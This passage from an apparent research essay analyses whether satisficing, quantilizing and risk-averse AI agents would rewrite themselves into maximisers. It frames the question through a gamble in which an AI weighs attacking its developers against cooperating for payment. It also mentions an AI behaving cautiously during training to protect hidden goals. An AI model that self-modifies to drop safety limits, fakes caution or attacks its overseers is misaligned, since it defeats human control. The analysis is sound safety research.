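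The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but it doesn't have to, because keeping its present rule is also acceptable if that rule already meets the target. The change is hard to reverse, though, because satisficing often breaks a maximiser's rule, even though maximising never breaks a satisficer's rule when the target is within reach. Suppose a satisficer redesigns itself 100 times, and each time there is a 1% chance that the acceptable design it picks is a maximiser. It would have about a 63% chance of becoming a maximiser at some point, and after that it would want to remain one.

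### The game show

One of Armstrong's readers described a case in which a satisficer has to change. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips is about to appear on a game show, where the host tosses a coin. If the agent loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9 paperclips, then 10 if it turns those down.

The agent knows that if it stays a satisficer and wins the toss, it will accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet its target. Before the toss, its expected number of paperclips is therefore

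½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

A maximiser would hold out for 10, so its expected number is

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Becoming a maximiser meets the target and staying a satisficer doesn't, so the agent rewrites itself.

The problem arises because the agent makes one decision at a time. Before the toss, it applies its target to the average of winning and losing. After a win, it ignores the 8 paperclips it might have received had it lost, and settles for 9. A satisficer that chose a complete plan before the toss and stuck to it would plan to refuse the first offer, and would not need to rewrite itself. It would act as a maximiser does in this game, but when several plans met its target, it could still choose among them by its own tie-breaking rule.

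In a similar case, a satisficer that would normally cooperate gives itself a reason to attack. Suppose an expected-value satisficer has a target of 100 units and takes the safer option whenever two are acceptable, so it cooperates for a sure 100 units. Now suppose its developers will toss a coin. On tails they will give it 50 units, and on heads it can either cooperate for 100 units or attack at the usual odds. If it keeps its rule, it can expect 75 units before the toss, which is below its target. If it becomes a linear maximiser, it will attack on heads and can expect 50,025 units, which meets the target.

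A much smaller change would also work. If the redesigned agent attacked about once in every 2,000 times the coin landed heads, and otherwise cooperated, it would average 100 units overall. A satisficer that preferred safety when choosing between redesigns would favour this one, if it thought of it. A satisficer that took the first acceptable redesign it found, as Simon's would, might instead become a linear maximiser.

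### Which satisficers have a reason to change?

Armstrong's argument works only for an agent that compares an average with its target. The table shows how an agent following each of the three satisficing rules would judge becoming a maximiser. The target is 9 paperclips in the game show and 100 units in the test gamble.

| Rule | Game show: keeps its rule | Game show: becomes a maximiser | Test gamble after a coin toss: keeps its rule | Test gamble after a coin toss: becomes a linear maximiser |
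|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value satisficer | 8.5, too low | 9, acceptable | 75, too low | 50,025, acceptable |
| Capped-utility agent | 8.5 | 8.5 | 75 | About 25 |
| Target-probability agent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.005% |

In the game show, the capped-utility agent has no reason to become a linear maximiser, because it values 10 paperclips no more than 9. In the test gamble, it has a strong reason not to become one, because a linear maximiser would take long shots that are nearly worthless to a capped-utility agent. A reader of Armstrong's post also argued that a maximiser that accepts such gambles would be a poor replacement for an agent that caps each outcome.

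Another reader objected that Armstrong had assumed the conclusion. The reader argued that if an agent's utility rises without limit and its contentment is a separate restriction, the agent will see the restriction as an unnecessary burden and drop it when it can. The reader compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible but obeys the law, and who can suspend the law whenever he likes. Armstrong replied that satisficers of one kind tend to become maximisers, while those with bounded utility already are maximisers. Since both accepted this, they disagreed mainly about the word "satisficer". The distinction still matters to a designer, because contentment is more likely to last if it is part of what the agent values than if it is a separate restriction.

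Someone else suggested that a satisficer with several targets would be safer, because maximising one quantity could ruin the others. Armstrong answered that the designer could combine two targets, *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub>, into a single utility function,

*U*<sub>3</sub> = min(*U*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>1</sub>, *U*<sub>2</sub> − *N*<sub>2</sub>),

and the agent could then become a maximiser of *U*<sub>3</sub>. But this maximiser may be less interested in a long shot. Its score depends on whichever quantity does worse against its target, so a billion units of resources are worth little to it unless victory would also increase the other quantity.

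If an expected-value satisficer's utility is linear in resources, becoming a maximiser makes it attack in all three versions of the test gamble. This changes its behaviour only when cooperating yields 100 units, because it already attacks when cooperating yields 50 or 0. If its target instead applies to the average of a utility capped at 100 units, becoming a maximiser turns it into a capped-utility agent, which attacks only when the alternative is shutdown.

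### Agents that also have an upper limit

In 2017 Armstrong described agents that have a reason not to become maximisers. The doubly bounded satisficer in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 95 and 105 units in the test gamble, it would refuse to become a linear maximiser, because that would raise its expected utility to 100,000.

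The upper limit helps only if it is below the best result the agent could achieve. Suppose the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it picks. Picking at random averages 1/2, and always picking the larger number averages 2/3. An agent that aims for an average of about 1/2 can pick at random, but one that aims for about 2/3 has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser.

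In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong gave an example in which no maximiser could take the agent's place, whatever its utility function. There are three options, worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an average between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one option, and the agent must decide in advance which of the remaining two it would take in each case. It can plan to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages

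(0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5.

This plan is circular, so no ranking of the options would produce it. Every fixed plan that follows a ranking averages less than 4 or more than 6. The agent could also average 5 by choosing at random.

Such an agent may still rewrite itself. In this example it could wait to see which option disappears, take 5 if it can, and otherwise choose at random between 0 and 10. But if the options were worth 0, 4 and 11, it might be left with 0 and 4 and could not then get an average above 4, so it would want to commit to a plan beforehand. Armstrong told a reader that agents of this kind are highly unstable and usually turn into something else very quickly. They avoid becoming maximisers, but they are not reflectively stable.

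Agents that are not maximisers can also have odd attitudes to information. Suppose an agent wants its estimate of some probability to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would settle the question. The agent may prefer not to watch it unless it can first rewrite itself to ignore unwelcome information, in which case the video would do no harm.

The design's main weakness is that, like an agent aiming for an exact average, it can mix an extreme plan with a useless one. For example, it could build a linear maximiser with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise follow the useless plan. An upper limit on the average therefore makes delegation to a maximiser rarer but doesn't rule it out, and any linear maximiser the agent builds will attack.

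### Does a quantilizer stay a quantilizer?

A quantilizer is safer than a maximiser because of how it chooses, but it may not keep choosing that way. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds another agent. They therefore doubt that quantilizing will "tile", that is, that quantilizers will build other quantilizers.

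A related objection applies to any agent that deliberately randomises its choices. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes the standard form, in which an agent that sometimes picks actions that are worse by its own utility function has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops. In the test gamble with a payment of 100 units, the 0.01-quantilizer from the earlier example averages about 110 units, while a linear maximiser averages 100,000. Rewriting itself as a maximiser would therefore rank very highly among the quantilizer's options.

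But MIRI points out that maximising may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer doesn't simply take the highest-ranked option, so it will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution, however much utility this would bring. If people in the agent's position would do so once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10 million.

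Both claims can be true. A quantilizer has no motive to preserve its method, but a sound base distribution makes it unlikely to abandon that method in any particular way. The probability depends on the agent's job. A base distribution drawn from office workers might contain almost no cases of building a maximiser, while one drawn from software engineers could contain many, because writing programs that search for the best solution is part of their work. If one in 200 of the engineers' actions would create a dangerous maximiser, and those actions ranked highest, a 0.01-quantilizer would take one of them half the time.

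A single handover of control can also be permanent. If a quantilizer has a 1 in 10 million chance of handing over control at each decision, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in a million decisions. The quantilizer's bound doesn't limit the new agent, and whether that agent takes the test gamble depends on what it maximises.

Other designs also have difficulty passing on a rule to a successor. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent has to trust its successor to pursue the agent's goals, even though it can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do. By 2019, formal results on this problem covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers aiming for a threshold. A satisficer may therefore justify trusting a successor that meets its target, but this doesn't give it a reason to make that successor another satisficer.

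### The pressure to avoid sure losses

Other agents might become maximisers because inconsistent preferences can cost them money. In a summary for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Harris describes an agent that would pay $1 to swap an apple for an orange and another $1 to swap back, leaving it with its original apple and $2 less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

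The argument that such losses will turn AI systems into maximisers relies on four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it would swap B for a good enough chance of A with C as the alternative, but would keep B if that chance were poor enough.
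- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. If breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to sure losses, and highly capable AI systems avoid sure losses, then those systems should act like maximisers.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects this argument, partly because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to remove any risk of some terrible outcome, however tiny the risk. The agent gets at least a tiny reduction in risk for its penny, so this isn't a sure loss. Bales also doubts that AI systems would avoid such payments, since one that considered the outcome infinitely bad might find them sensible.

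This gap leaves open whether an agent will take gambles because of the size of the payoff. An agent that would never risk a sure 100 units for any prize, even at excellent odds, breaks continuity and refuses the test gamble. Continuity is also broken by an agent that would risk its 100 units for any chance of a billion, however small, but this agent attacks. If both agents satisfy the other three axioms, the known money pumps don't work against either.

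Independence has a clearer effect on nothing-to-lose gambles. If an agent prefers a billion units to none, this axiom requires it to prefer a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion to certain shutdown, provided failure is no worse than shutdown. The agents that ignore very small chances break the axiom, because they are indifferent between that gamble and shutdown. Pressure to satisfy independence could therefore make them attack when they would otherwise have no reason to.

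### How strong is the pressure?

Bales argues that avoiding money pumps is less valuable than it appears. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. A person with that much skill and motivation could often cheat the agent in ways that even perfectly consistent preferences would not prevent, such as by lying to it or by knowing more about the stock market.

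Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at its work. If the agent distinguishes finely enough between possible situations, computing exactly what a maximiser would choose is too hard, although the agent might still approximate it.

Designing a consistent successor has another drawback for an agent. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its successor can't keep all three preferences, so it might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to get A rather than C, which the original agent would see as paying to make things worse.

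Successful organisations tolerate inconsistent preferences. A company board of three that votes by majority can favour X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Companies under strong competitive pressure still use majority voting. Bales presents such examples as suggestive rather than decisive, and a company board is only a rough guide to how an AI system would develop. But the examples do show that competition doesn't always remove preferences that someone could in theory exploit.

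Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the risk of sure losses will push capable systems some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in common situations where someone is likely to exploit them. We can infer little from this about which gambles they will take. An agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple seems inconsistent, but it can be described as a maximiser that values a banana most at one time, a carrot at another and an apple at a third. Unless we limit what the utility function can contain, we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour by calling it a maximiser.

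Becoming consistent can also make an agent bolder or more cautious. The agent described earlier accepts 1,000 exchanges that take it from a sure 100 units to the test gamble, then pays to return to the start. It could escape this cycle by becoming more cautious and refusing one of the exchanges, or by becoming bolder and preferring the final gamble. Forethought notes that CARA agents satisfy all four axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on them and give them no reason to become bolder.

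### Many gambles at once

A risk-averse agent can start to act like a risk-neutral one, without changing its preferences, if it considers many gambles together. Wilkinson (2022) explains in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* that each decision an agent makes is one in a very long sequence. Good and bad luck tend to even out over many independent gambles, so an agent that would refuse any one of them may prefer taking them all to refusing them all.

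Suppose an agent whose utility is the square root of its resources will face the test gamble several times, with a payment of 100 units each time. A failed attack doesn't end the sequence, and the agent must choose a single policy for all rounds. The table compares this agent with a CARA agent with α = 0.01.

| Rounds | Square-root agent: always cooperates | Square-root agent: always attacks | CARA agent: always cooperates | CARA agent: always attacks |
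|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 31.62 | 31.61 | 0.99995 | 0.0010 |
| 11 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 0.99998 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 100 | 315 | Almost 1 | 0.01 |

With 11 rounds, the square-root agent switches to attacking every time. Its utility from cooperating grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while its chance of at least one victory grows almost in proportion to that number. The prospect of repeated gambles also makes the risk-weighted agent that squares probabilities bolder, although its existing savings don't. It too switches at 11 rounds, when it values attacking at about 1,209 units and cooperating at 1,100.

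The CARA agent never switches. The economist Paul Samuelson published the relevant result in 1963: if such an agent would refuse each of several independent gambles, it would also refuse the whole set. The reason is that the exponential function turns sums into products. If *X* is the result of one round and *N* is the number of rounds,

average of e<sup>−α × total</sup> = (average of e<sup>−α*X*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

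The agent tries to make this number as small as possible. For one round, it is 0.9999 if the agent attacks and about 0.37 if it cooperates. With more rounds, both numbers are raised to the same power, so cooperating still gives the smaller number and the agent cooperates. In the shutdown version, cooperating gives exactly 1 and attacking gives slightly less, so the agent attacks however many rounds there are.

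### Copies that choose alike

The gambles can also happen at the same time. If 11 copies of the square-root agent each face the test gamble once and care about their combined resources, each would prefer that they all attack. They might agree to do this, or each might attack because it reasons that the other copies will choose as it does.

Wilkinson (2022) makes a similar argument about evidential decision theory in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* The theory tells an agent to treat its choice as evidence about everything else, including the choices of similar agents. Wilkinson argues that, on plausible assumptions about the world, the theory requires agents to be risk-neutral, at least in moral decisions. A purely selfish agent could escape this conclusion. If each copy cares only about the resources it receives itself, it compares a sure 100 units with a single long shot and cooperates.

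The arguments also work only if the gambles are independent. In a real rebellion, one failed attack would probably lead developers to restrict or shut down the other copies, so the copies would lose their payments together. The arguments apply better to many small risks, or to agents too far apart to affect each other's chances.

Forethought regards the CARA agent's resistance to these arguments as evidence that CARA is reflectively stable. It acknowledges that real systems could only approximate CARA, so they might be vulnerable to the same arguments. But it replies that they couldn't remove their computational limits by changing their preferences. This reply works best for a system that errs only in calculation. If training gave a system a utility function that resembled CARA for small sums but kept rising for enormous ones, repeated gambles could make it bolder even if it calculated perfectly.

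### Changes that come from training

Training can also change a system's learned policy when the system has no motive to change it and doesn't choose or foresee the result. Reflective stability offers little protection against this, because even a system that would never rewrite itself could lose its caution when its developers train it for something else.

Forethought identifies this danger in its own plans. Developers could teach an AI caution by having it choose between gambles for real money. But most of its training must teach other skills, and that training might reward a different attitude to risk. Forethought therefore suggests paying the AI during ordinary training, using a formula that makes payments grow faster than rewards. With α at 0.01, a system that starts with nothing might receive the following payments for a one-step task.

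| Reward | Payment |
|---|---|
| 1 point | $10.54 |
| 5 points | $69.31 |
| 9 points | $230.26 |

An even chance of 1 or 9 points has the same average reward as a sure 5 points. In money, the gamble is worth about $120 on average and the sure option is worth $69.31. A system that is indifferent between the two therefore treats money as a CARA agent would. In general, under the formula, ranking policies by average reward gives the same order as ranking them by CARA utility, so training for skill also rewards the desired attitude to money.

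The method can't distinguish between attitudes to risk when a task has only two possible rewards, because every agent that prefers the higher reward also prefers the highest chance of getting it. Forethought suggests creating more than two possible rewards by penalising long answers or letting the AI bet on its own success.

A deeper problem is that the payments always follow the rewards, so a system that ignored the money and cared only about its average reward would score just as well as one with CARA preferences about money. Training alone can't determine whether a system will come to value the money or the reward, as Turner argued about anything that always accompanies reward. An AI that already had ambitious goals and understood its training might also behave cautiously to protect those goals. Forethought hopes to teach risk aversion early, before a system develops such goals.

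Self-modification and training could eventually overlap. Bales describes an AI that changes the algorithms or data developers use to train its successor. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) asks whether alignment will have to be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate useful intellectual work, such as alignment research, to AI. It notes that language models at the time didn't yet seem to fail for lack of this stability, but they had little opportunity to redesign themselves.

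A satisficer that helped to train its successor would face a similar choice to the agent in the game show, but with less control over the result. If it rewarded the successor for acquiring resources without limit, it would encourage the successor to act like the linear maximiser, including by attacking at 1 in 10,000 odds. If it rewarded the successor only for reaching 100 units, the successor would do best by acting like a target-probability agent, which cooperates if that brings it 100 units but attacks if cooperating would bring only 50.
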